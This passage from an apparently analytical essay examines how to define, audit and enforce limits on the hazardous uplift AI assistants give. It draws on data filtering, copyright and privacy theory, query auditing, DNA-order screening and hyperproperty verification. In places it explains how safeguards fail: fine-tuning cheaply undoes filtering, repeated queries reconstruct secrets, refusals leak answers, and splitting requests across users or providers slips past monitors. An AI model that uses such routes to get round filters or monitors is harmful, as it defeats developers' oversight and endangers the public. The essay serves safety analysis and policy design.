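Another option is to alter the documents a model learns from, so that the model treats a different fact as true. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Deep Ignorance*, hoping that false information would suppress dangerous knowledge. They had an AI model rewrite biology texts with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This was not clearly better than leaving the originals out, and further training on the false texts often raised the model's score on tests of the knowledge they were meant to suppress.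 The researchers suspect that altering texts one at a time failed to give the model a coherent set of false beliefs, which someone would need in order to change a scientific fact for a comparison.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

Training data, unlike the laws of chemistry, could have been different. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use this to define noninterference for machine learning. Let D_U be the part of a dataset D that everyone in a group of users U may read. The system is noninterfering if, for any group U, any question and any two datasets D and D′,

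if D_U = D′_U, each reply has the same probability with D as with D′

Documents that the users may not read therefore can't affect the replies. The definition correctly allows the assistant to repeat the library book, because a book that everyone may read belongs to D_U and so is the same in both datasets.

Near access-freeness allows a limited difference instead of none. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, devised it for copyright cases, in which a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model that was trained without access to C. In its strictest version, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and reply y,

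log₂( p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ) ≤ k

Any reply is then at most 2ᵏ times as likely from p as from the model that never saw C. The same bound holds for the total probability of any set of replies. This is useful because a weapons rule would have to cover every reply that conveys a dangerous idea, however it is worded, whereas copyright protects only wording. If the safe model's training data contained no source of that idea, the bound would cover all those replies together.

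The right value of k depends on how long the secret is. If the safe model has a 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular page by accident, a limit of 20 bits raises that chance to at most 2⁻²⁸⁰, which is still negligible. But a model with no information about the vault has a 1 in 100 chance of outputting the code, so a limit of 6.64 bits would let the assistant output it every time. Vyas and colleagues point out that a few bits of leakage are unlikely to violate copyright but could seriously violate privacy. Like private information, a hazardous fact can be short, so a few bits of leakage could be enough to reveal it.

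They also describe a way to build such a model. A developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one part, and trains a model on each part. For every possible reply, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If only one model has memorised a page, the other gives it a tiny probability, so the combined model should rarely produce it.

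*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that this can fail completely. In the vault example, suppose one model has seen the memo and always outputs "47", while the other picks a code at random. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.01 for "47" and 0 for every other code, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs "47" every time. The theorem still holds, because the guaranteed k depends on the prompt and is 6.64 bits here. Cohen proves a general version, in which a prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas makes the combined model reproduce the work word for word.

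Another weakness of using a fixed k for every prompt is that the guarantee applies to each reply separately. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a fair coin toss. With k = 0.1, the real model may say "heads" 53.6% of the time when a given binary digit of the code is 1, and 46.4% of the time when it is 0. After about a thousand repetitions, the more common answer gives the correct digit 99% of the time. Cohen proves that a user can reconstruct an entire training set this way, however small k is.

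Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces after the whole interaction. A user is β-blameless if they would copy a work with probability at most β when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. Replacing "copies" with "succeeds" gives a plausible rule about uplift, because it covers any number of questions and whatever the actor already knows. But the rule still passes an agent that can open the vault without the memo, since the agent is present on both sides of the comparison.

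Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one item in the data, can provide this guarantee if each protected work affects at most one item. In that case κ is roughly e^ε × β × N, where ε is the privacy parameter and N is the number of protected works to which the data give access. With ε = 5, N = 1 and the vault's β of 0.01, the bound is about 1.5, so it guarantees nothing. The assumption that each work affects at most one item is also unrealistic for science, since textbooks, papers and lecture notes all explain the same facts.

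### What filtered models can still do

Developers can make this comparison in practice by training a model without hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models scored at chance on one test of related but harmless knowledge that didn't show the alternative answers, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

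In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens (words and word fragments). They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

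One reason to filter tokens is that models can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford cite an earlier finding that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases inside English documents. Whether a model was "trained without the material" is therefore a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

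Filtering is also reversible if an actor can download the model and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone who already had a suitable dataset could undo this safeguard for less than $100.

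Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving such proteins, with little effect on other tasks, and the loss was greater for larger models. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and this cost about $80 even for the largest model.

A filtered language model can also use hazardous material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with a supplied abstract.

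Vyas and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the output doesn't violate near access-freeness. They consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what a user pastes into it. The analogy is weaker for help with a task. Suppose an actor finds the locksmith's manual for the vault but can't follow it, and an assistant explains each step. A model trained without any text about vaults might explain the manual just as well as one trained with it. Changing the training data would then make no difference, although removing the assistant would leave the actor stuck.

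O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model is likely to offer limited uplift when it needs a search tool to find the information, because people could use the tool themselves. We can't tell from their test whether this is true, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The test therefore couldn't measure whether the model helps someone who has the document but doesn't understand it. The argument is even less convincing for protein models, because a person can read a paper but can't predict the effect of a mutation by reading thousands of sequences.

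Companies that keep their models on their own servers could benefit from this ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a library of sensitive documents only when a trusted user is asking. Wutschitz and colleagues favour a similar design, in which the model looks up only documents the current user is allowed to read, because it is useful and strictly noninterfering. Such a design also makes hazardous knowledge an input again, so a tester can replace a document in the library and check whether the model's replies to an untrusted user change. This comparison had seemed impossible because scientific facts are fixed.

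### Knowledge the assistant can't see

In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed, as a privacy goal, that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal cannot be achieved. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* proves a general version of this result for any useful database, and identifies the side information an attacker may have as the main obstacle.

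Suppose someone knows only that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Neither this fact nor a database of average heights by nationality reveals much about her height on its own, but together they reveal it exactly, whether or not Gross is in the database.

The same thing can happen with the vault. Suppose an actor asks the assistant for yesterday's winning raffle number, which is 61. The number was equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99, and the actor can't find it elsewhere. The actor also has a note giving the last two digits of the sum of the raffle number and the vault code, which are 08. By itself, the note is compatible with all 100 codes, and the raffle number has nothing to do with the vault. But once the assistant answers "61", the actor can work out that the code is 47.

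Somebody could write such a note for any answer the actor can't predict. An answer with fewer possible values would reveal less of the code, but only a completely predictable answer would reveal nothing, and the actor wouldn't need an assistant to get that. The note is artificial, since its writer could have told the actor the code directly. Still, it shows that an assistant can't infer from its own answer how much that answer will help.

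A rule against uplift must specify what actors may already know. A rule that covers only the assistant's replies can't guarantee anything about what an actor will be able to do, but if it must protect against every possible piece of side knowledge, it forbids every useful answer. The rule could specify this knowledge with a set of possible priors, as Glukhov and colleagues do, or with a fixed baseline year.

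Dwork's solution was differential privacy, which limits only how much one person's record can change the results. Anyone who knows the fact about Lithuanian women can still learn Gross's height, but her taking part makes hardly any difference. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. It is weaker than what Dalenius wanted because the harm may still happen. Training a model with differential privacy could guarantee that no single document has much effect on the model, even if the model teaches a dangerous procedure that it learned from thousands of documents.

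### Two assistants that know the code

A similar problem arises when we remove one assistant at a time. Suppose two assistants would each tell the code to anyone who asks. If we remove only one, the actor asks the other and still gets in, so each has an uplift of zero. If we remove both, the actor's chance of getting in falls from 1 to 0.01, so together they have an uplift of 0.99.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a standard objection to the view that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully claim that the victim would have died anyway, but this hardly excuses them. Parfit's answer is that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all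 acted differently, the harm would not have happened.

This works well for the vault. The two assistants form such a group, and a third that only says good morning doesn't belong to it. But someone has to decide which contributors the test may remove. If the test may remove the library, an assistant that repeats the book has an uplift of 0.09, because without the book the actor has only a 1 in 100 chance. If the test must leave other assistants in place, both assistants that reveal the code have an uplift of zero. A satisfactory rule would keep the library and remove the assistants. OpenAI's 2021 baseline does roughly this, while a baseline that includes existing AI, such as Meta's, keeps the other assistants.

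The difference grows when developers release models one after another. Suppose each new model may raise an actor's chance of success by at most five percentage points compared with what was available the day before. If each model adds four points, ten releases raise the chance from 1% to 41%, and no model exceeds the limit. With a baseline fixed before the first release, the second model would exceed it. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards collectively over time.

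A clause of this kind in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high-risk capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The safeguards triggered by a capability threshold can therefore depend on what competitors have done since 2021, even though the threshold itself depends on a baseline from that year.

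These conditions prevent OpenAI from being the first to weaken its safeguards, but they offer less protection once another developer has weakened theirs. If another assistant already tells everyone the code, telling it again doesn't increase the overall risk. Most of the protection then comes from the requirement to stay ahead of the other developer, which is easier to meet the weaker that developer's safeguards are.

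Copyright law is stricter about the same excuse. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, quoted by Cohen, write that it is no defence that "you would have copied the work from somewhere else". The comparison with weapons is inexact because a court assigns liability for past acts, while a developer tries to prevent future harm. If a dangerous open-weight model is already on thousands of computers, withholding the same answer from everyone else may inconvenience honest users without preventing an attack. The moving baseline is the right way to judge what one more release would change, but it is a poor basis for a standard that every developer has to meet.

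### What would settle the choice

An experiment could resolve part of the disagreement. Researchers could give three groups the same harmless but difficult laboratory task and the same documents. One group would have only the documents, the second would also have a model trained without material on the subject, and the third a model trained with it. If the two groups with models did equally well and much better than the documents-only group, comparing the models would be a poor substitute for removing the assistant. If the group with the filtered model did almost no better than the documents-only group, developers could reasonably use the easier comparison between models for systems that only give advice. A trial of agents that buy things or operate equipment would need to include the tools for doing so, because an agent may not need hazardous knowledge to use them.

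Whether the baseline should include other developers' assistants depends on what the rule is for, so no experiment can decide it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release will change, so it should count what is already available. A regulator writing a rule for all companies has good reason to remove all their assistants from the baseline at once. Otherwise every company could comply while the total uplift grew without limit.

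## Do separately harmless contributions add up?

A regulator who removes every company's assistant from the baseline at once is judging them all together. Other rules apply to a single answer, one user's history or one provider's traffic. The choice matters because a contribution that is harmless alone can complete something dangerous.

Suppose an actor gets the first digit of the vault's code from one assistant and the second from another. Either digit alone gives an uplift of 0.09, but both together give 0.99, more than five times the sum of the separate uplifts. The leaked information is additive, since each digit leaks 3.32 bits and the whole code contains 6.64. But each digit multiplies the chance of success by ten, so the second digit received adds 0.90. The combined uplift can also be less than the sum of the separate uplifts. If both assistants give the first digit, the second assistant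 adds nothing.

A rule that caps uplift at ten percentage points would therefore allow giving either digit to an actor who has neither, but forbid giving it to an actor who already has the other. Applying the rule requires knowing what the actor already has.

| What the rule judges together | A combination it misses |
|---|---|
| One answer | Both digits, in two answers to one user |
| One user's history | One digit to each of two users who share notes |
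| One provider's traffic | One digit from each of two companies |
| All providers' traffic | One digit from a company, the other from the library book |

Including the library's contents in every actor's baseline handles the last row. The other rows require records, and each wider unit means keeping and comparing records about more people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

### Totals that reveal a salary

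Researchers first studied this problem in statistical databases, whose operators publish totals and averages but keep each person's entry secret. Suppose a firm answers questions about groups of staff:

- The five people in the design office earn 250,000 in total.
- The four who work full time earn 210,000 in total.
- The one who works part time therefore earns 40,000.

Neither total reveals anyone's salary, but the difference between them does.

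One defence is query auditing. The auditor records past questions and answers, and refuses a new question if its answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal somebody's entry. In the example, the auditor gives the first total and refuses the second. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes auditing as flexible and as releasing as much information as possible, compared with other protections.

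The auditor still has to decide whether to keep a separate record for each user or a single record for everyone. Separate records fail if two users share their answers. A single record is safer, but then earlier users' questions limit what later users can learn. Someone who needed the total for full-time staff would be refused because another user had already asked for the total for the whole office.

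### When a refusal is an answer

A refusal can reveal the code, as with the monitor that tracked the actor's belief. If the vault assistant says "no" to a wrong guess and "I cannot say" to the right one, the refusal confirms the guess. An actor with ten questions and one try at the dial then succeeds with probability 0.11, the same as if the assistant had openly confirmed correct guesses.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that ordinary query auditing has the same flaw. Suppose a database holds three secret numbers and the auditor refuses a query only when a true answer would reveal one of them.

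1. The asker requests the sum, and the auditor answers 15.
2. The asker requests the largest number, and the auditor refuses.
3. The largest number can't be below 5, because the sum would then be below 15. If it were above 5, the answer wouldn't reveal which entry was the largest or what the others were, so the auditor would have given it.
4. The largest number must therefore be 5, which means that all three numbers are 5.

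The refusal has revealed the entire database. Kenthapadi and colleagues concluded that a method for checking whether past answers have already revealed a secret (offline auditing) can't simply be reused to decide which new questions to answer (online auditing).

Their remedy is to make refusals predictable. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, which the asker already has. It refuses if the true answer would reveal an entry in any database consistent with the earlier answers. After the sum of 15, three fives are still possible, so the auditor always refuses to give the largest number. The asker could have predicted this refusal and learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, although the answer "9" would not have revealed whose number it was.

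In the vault example, a simulatable assistant refuses to say whether a guess is right if the actor can't yet rule that guess out. If both of them know from the library book that the first digit is 4, the assistant can say that the code isn't 12. It may also say whether the code is even, since several codes remain either way. But if the rule only forbids letting the actor become certain of the code, the assistant can keep answering such questions until two or three codes are left. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also consider a version that limits how far the answers may shift the asker's probabilities.

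The same distinction plausibly applies to filters on language models, although the database research didn't cover them. If a filter checks a draft answer and blocks it only when it is hazardous, the user learns something about the answer from whether it was blocked. If the filter uses only the question and the earlier conversation, the user learns less, but more questions with harmless answers are blocked.

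Even when its refusals are predictable, a database can reveal sensitive data by answering questions about related facts. If pay depends on job grade, for example, an answer about an employee's grade can reveal their salary. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* addresses such dependencies with a standard called full deniability, which requires that the answers reveal nothing about the sensitive data. Applying this standard to hazardous scientific facts would rule out much ordinary science, as strict noninterference does.

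### Classifying a compilation

American secrecy law has an explicit rule about accumulation. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how federal agencies classify information, and *Compilation*, a section of NASA's regulations, restates its rule on combining items. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions:

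- the relationship itself meets the standards for classification, and
- the individual items don't otherwise reveal it.

The rule is older than the 2009 order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the same conditions from the previous order when it reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

The first condition concerns whether the combination is harmful, and the second concerns what it adds to its parts. The second is close to the comparison in the definition of uplift, but under the law, assembly counts as a contribution of its own. By this reasoning, an assistant that gathered scattered facts from a library and arranged them into a working procedure could add something dangerous even though it supplied no new facts.

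*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter by Arvin Quist, argues that because secrecy is expensive, governments should classify only information that needs protection and that they can keep from an adversary. An adversary who can find and combine the items unaided gains little from the government's compilation. Officials could instead classify one of the items, which protects the combination without a special rule. Like blocking one share of a divided secret, this also keeps the item from honest users.

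The general idea behind the rule is called the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial that minor pieces of information can become important in combination. The theory becomes controversial when officials use it to justify withholding information. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, found that American agencies relied on the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001 when refusing requests for government documents. He accepts that the theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invite abuse, and that courts should examine such claims more closely. Charles Davis, a scholar of public records interviewed by Defense Media Network, also objects that the theory is vague enough to justify withholding almost anything an agency calls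 dangerous.

Such claims are hard to refute because an official can always say that an unknown adversary might hold the missing pieces, and nobody can prove otherwise. The raffle example, in which a number revealed the vault's code to someone with the right note, shows that this argument applies to any answer the actor can't predict. A developer could use it to refuse almost any scientific question.

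The text of the classification order sets a stricter test than the mosaic argument, because the items must together reveal a particular relationship. A rule on uplift could be equally strict, requiring a developer that withheld a harmless answer to identify the other pieces, what the combination would produce, and why some realistic actor might have them. An auditor could check those claims in private, since publishing them would reveal how to combine the pieces.

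### DNA orders across suppliers

The synthetic DNA market shows what it takes to judge a whole industry's orders. Companies make DNA and RNA to order for laboratories. According to Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a responsible supplier checks each order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. But a supplier can examine only its own orders, and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. Gammack, who writes as a supplier, says that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work.

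*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice in the mid-2000s. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. People and institutions that receive federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Earlier federal guidance, in ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*,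 recommended keeping records for at least three years.

As NTI describes it, the policy centralises reports about flagged orders but leaves the full order records with each supplier. These records are mainly useful for what is called the offline task in database auditing, since investigators could collect them after an incident and work out what somebody had bought. The online task is to judge a new order by what the same customer has bought elsewhere, which would require some way to compare suppliers' records before the order is filled.

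Policy researchers have proposed such a system. The RAND report *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster and colleagues, 2024) recommended a database of order information as part of a way to recognise suspicious purchases involving several suppliers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposed a federal database or a platform for sharing information.

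Other proposals would extend the duty to screen. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and apply the requirement to every supplier, regardless of who funds the buyer. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on a June 2026 letter in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

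The market is international, so a national database would be incomplete. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. Common standards would make records easier to compare across borders, but wouldn't by themselves give anyone permission to compare them.

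Safeguards don't add up evenly either. In a model that IFP developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, increasing screening from 10% to 20% of suppliers makes little difference, but protection improves quickly above 50 to 60%. A supplier that measured only its own effect might conclude that screening was hardly worth the expense, even if an industry-wide requirement would be very effective.

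Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio is increasingly optimistic about combining signs of misuse from different parts of the supply chain, not just from DNA orders. Its new programme will start with services such as contract research organisations and automated laboratories, along with some physical materials. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to warn the police, to complement refusing requests and controlling access. AI agents that book laboratory work would leave records with these service providers, so pooled evidence could cover AI help that never appears in a chat.

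### Why the pieces may not matter

Most combinations of harmless answers are useless. A user who has received 100 answers has 4,950 pairs of them and 161,700 sets of three. A monitor that checked every set of three and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise about 16 false alarms for that user alone. Checking so many combinations would also take a lot of computation. A practical monitor therefore has to start with a short list of dangerous outcomes and look for progress towards them, so it can find only the combinations its designers thought of.

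Putting the pieces together may also take expertise that the actor lacks. The vault example understates this difficulty, because two digits have only two possible orders, while ten steps have more than 3.6 million. Someone who can't tell which order is right doesn't yet have a procedure. This is a strong objection to counting pieces mechanically, but it doesn't show that accumulation is harmless, because an assistant can also supply the right order. Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, in which combined answers improved a weaker model's performance, suggests that a second model can do at least some of the assembly.

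In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than those without. This null result is weaker support for the objection than it may seem, because a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Missing tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. Errors matter more when an actor needs many pieces. If each of ten pieces has an independent 0.9 probability of being correct, all ten are correct only 35% of the time. At 0.99, the figure is 90%. A modest improvement in individual answers can thus greatly improve the whole, and a test of single answers would understate this effect.

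### What pooled records cost

The mosaic theory applies to customers' privacy as much as to weapons. Somebody's questions about a medicine, a lease and a train timetable may each reveal little but together show that the person is ill and about to move. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of this reasoning in opinions on police surveillance, considering how long the monitoring lasted and how much it collected. The argument that harmless answers can add up to a dangerous capability also implies that harmless records can add up to an intrusive profile. For a biotechnology company, a complete list of DNA orders could reveal a product years before its launch.

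Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy from sharing customer records. *Query Auditing*, a UT Austin lecture, lists secure multi-party computation among the alternatives to auditing. It lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data, so suppliers or AI companies could in principle learn that a customer's combined record had crossed a threshold without exchanging the records. They would still have to establish that two accounts belong to the same customer. Whoever investigates after the threshold is crossed will probably also need to read some of the records, including those of innocent people.

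Monitoring would flag many innocent people. Suppose one in 100,000 users is collecting pieces of something dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags nine of the ten who are dangerous and about 10,000 who aren't, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. The monitor of distributed cyberattacks described earlier had a far easier ratio of one harmful conversation to every hundred harmless ones.

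NTI has warned that as DNA gets cheaper, reviewing orders and following up with customers takes a growing share of DNA synthesis suppliers' costs. IFP reports a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. At those prices, 10,000 checks would cost about $12,000 instead of $140,000, though neither figure includes the delay to the customer or the harm of a mistaken report to the police.

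The case for pooling is stronger for DNA orders than for conversations. IFP argues that a DNA sequence is much better evidence of intent than an order for common laboratory equipment. Most scientific questions also seem to be weaker evidence than a sequence, because students and attackers ask them in the same words. A company could reasonably check one user's history for progress towards a short list of outcomes, and share only serious alarms with other companies. Pooling everyone's conversations would be justified only with much better evidence that attackers spread their questions across providers.

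### What would settle it

An experiment could measure whether contributions add up. Researchers would choose a harmless but difficult laboratory task, divide the advice for it into two parts, A and B, and randomly give participants neither part, one part or both. If U is the uplift over the group with neither, the quantity of interest is

U(A and B) − U(A) − U(B)

For the two digits of the vault's code, this is 0.99 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.81. A result near zero in the laboratory would support judging answers separately, at least for that task and that kind of participant. A fifth group could receive both parts and a model that helps to combine them. If only that group did much better, developers should concentrate on requests for help combining parts and worry less about requests for the parts themselves. The task would have to be easier than the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, where too few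 participants succeeded for a clear comparison.

The right unit also depends on how often real actors use several accounts or providers, which researchers cannot measure in a laboratory. AI companies could use secure computation to count how many of the accounts they have each closed for suspected misuse belonged to customers of another company. This would involve only accounts already under suspicion. A very low count would weaken the case for pooling everyone else's records, although the count would miss people whom no company had suspected. DNA suppliers have less evidence, because IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Estimates of what a shared order database would catch therefore have to come from authorised tests.

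## Can a rule about many executions be checked or enforced?

Records from several companies help only if somebody can test them against the rule. Checking a rule means finding out whether a system complies with it, and enforcing it means preventing violations. A monitor that watches a single run can enforce many single-trajectory rules by halting the system, which is a large part of their appeal. Rules about many executions are harder to check and enforce, but how much harder depends on the form of the rule and where the system keeps the secret.

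### Two copies of the assistant

Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety rule about a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety rule about k copies of it. Let Sᵏ be the combined system, whose state at each step is a list of the k copies' states. For every k-safety hyperproperty K there is a safety property K′ such that

S satisfies K exactly when Sᵏ satisfies K′

One run of Sᵏ contains k runs of S, so a comparison between runs of S becomes a condition on a single run of Sᵏ. For the vault, we need two copies of the assistant that receive the same questions but hold different codes.

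| Step | Question to both copies | Copy with code 47 | Copy with code 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When does the bank open? | At nine | At nine |
| 2 | Is the code below 50? | I can't say | I can't say |
| 3 | What is the first digit? | 4 | 1 |

The safety rule for the pair is that the replies must match for as long as the questions have matched. This pair breaks the rule at step 3, and nothing later can undo that.

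A developer can also find an invariant to prove that the pair never breaks the rule, as for any other safety property. If the assistant keeps notes on the conversation, a suitable invariant is that both copies have identical notes. The notes are identical at the start because they are empty. They stay identical if the assistant works out each reply and each new note only from the question and its existing notes, and the replies are then identical too. The proof covers conversations of any length and all 4,950 pairs of different codes without running any of them. If the assistant consults the code at some step, the proof fails at that step, so the developer knows where to look.

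Earlier researchers used the same idea for two copies. In one version, a program runs to the end, then a second copy runs with all its variables renamed, and the goal is to prove that equal public inputs lead to equal public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider extended this to k copies. Their theorem doesn't cover generalized noninterference or SecS (the rule about secrets split into any number of shares), because neither is k-safety for any k.

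Each added copy also multiplies the work of checking. If one assistant can be in 100,000 states, two copies can be in 10 billion combinations of states and three copies in a quadrillion.

### What software can decide

Finkbeiner surveys how hard it is to answer three questions about a rule written in HyperLTL, the logic that compares several runs.

| Task | Question | General answer |
|---|---|---|
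| Model checking | Does this finite system obey the rule? | Decidable, at a cost that depends on the quantifiers |
| Satisfiability | Could any set of runs obey the rule? | Undecidable for rules of the form "for all runs there is a run" |
| Synthesis | Can a program build a system that obeys the rule? | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

The memory needed for model checking grows by an exponential each time the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists". Observational determinism has only "for all" quantifiers, so the memory grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Generalized noninterference has one switch, so the memory can grow polynomially with the number of states.

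Systems without loops are easier to check. One example is a conversation with a maximum length, if each state records everything said so far. But a check that needs only modest memory can still require a long search. If a reply contains 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, so nobody can check a language model by going through its states. These methods are more realistic for the software around a model, such as the program that decides which tools it may use.

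For rules without a switch, the tool MCHyper builds k copies of a circuit, adds a monitor for violations, and passes the result to an ordinary model checker. Bounded model checking explores the system only to a fixed depth, so it can miss a violation that comes later. For generalized noninterference, a checker can treat the search for the third run as a game. One player picks the first two runs, and the other tries to build the third step by step. The second player may lose only because it can't see what the first player will do later, so a loss doesn't prove that the system breaks the rule.

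Rule writers need to know whether a rule is satisfiable, meaning that some system could meet it. Suppose a regulator requires that replies never depend on the code and also that anyone who asks for the first digit receives it. No assistant can meet both requirements if the first digit can vary. Software can detect some contradictions of this kind. For rules with only "for all" quantifiers, checking satisfiability is as hard as it is for ordinary temporal logic. The tool EAHyper can also test whether one such rule implies another, so a company could use it to check that its internal rule is at least as strict as the law.

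Synthesis becomes decidable if the designer limits the size of the system or starts from an existing one. In controller synthesis, a program removes some of the optional moves from a model of the system until the rule holds. This is similar to adding refusals to an assistant.

### Which leakage limits a few runs can refute

Whether a limit on leakage is k-safety depends on how we measure leakage. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) classifies an upper limit as a safety hyperproperty under some definitions of leakage and a liveness hyperproperty under another. In the safety cases, the upper limit is k-safety if it is a fixed number. A lower limit, which requires a system to reveal at least a certain amount, is a liveness hyperproperty in every case the paper classifies.

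When leakage is defined as min-entropy leakage, three transcripts can be enough to prove that an assistant has broken a 1-bit limit. Suppose an assistant that never behaves randomly gets the same question under every code. It says "46" if the code is 46, "47" if the code is 47, and otherwise nothing. Because the codes are equally likely, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs. Three transcripts can show all three outputs, which gives 1.58 bits, and further transcripts can't reduce the number of outputs.

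The same assistant's Shannon leakage is only 0.16 bits, because it outputs nothing for 98 of the 100 codes. An auditor with only the three transcripts can't know this, since the assistant might reveal just as much about the other codes. If the number of possible secrets isn't fixed, further runs with no output could always bring the average below the limit, so no finite set of transcripts proves a violation. Glukhov and colleagues limit expected leakage, which is also an average, so a few transcripts are unlikely to show whether it exceeds their limit.

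*Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) credits Yasuoka and Terauchi with the first construction that expresses a limit of b bits as k-safety, with

k = 2ᵇ + 1

In the example, a limit of b = 1 bit requires k = 3 copies. The number of copies grows quickly, to 9 for a limit of 3 bits and 1,025 for a limit of 10 bits. Nine copies of a system with only a thousand states have 10²⁷ combinations of states. Self-composition is therefore practical only for very strict limits, which are the ones a useful assistant is most likely to break.

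### Monitoring several runs

In parallel monitoring, the monitor reads a fixed number of runs together, one step at a time. In sequential monitoring, runs arrive one after another, and the total number isn't known in advance.

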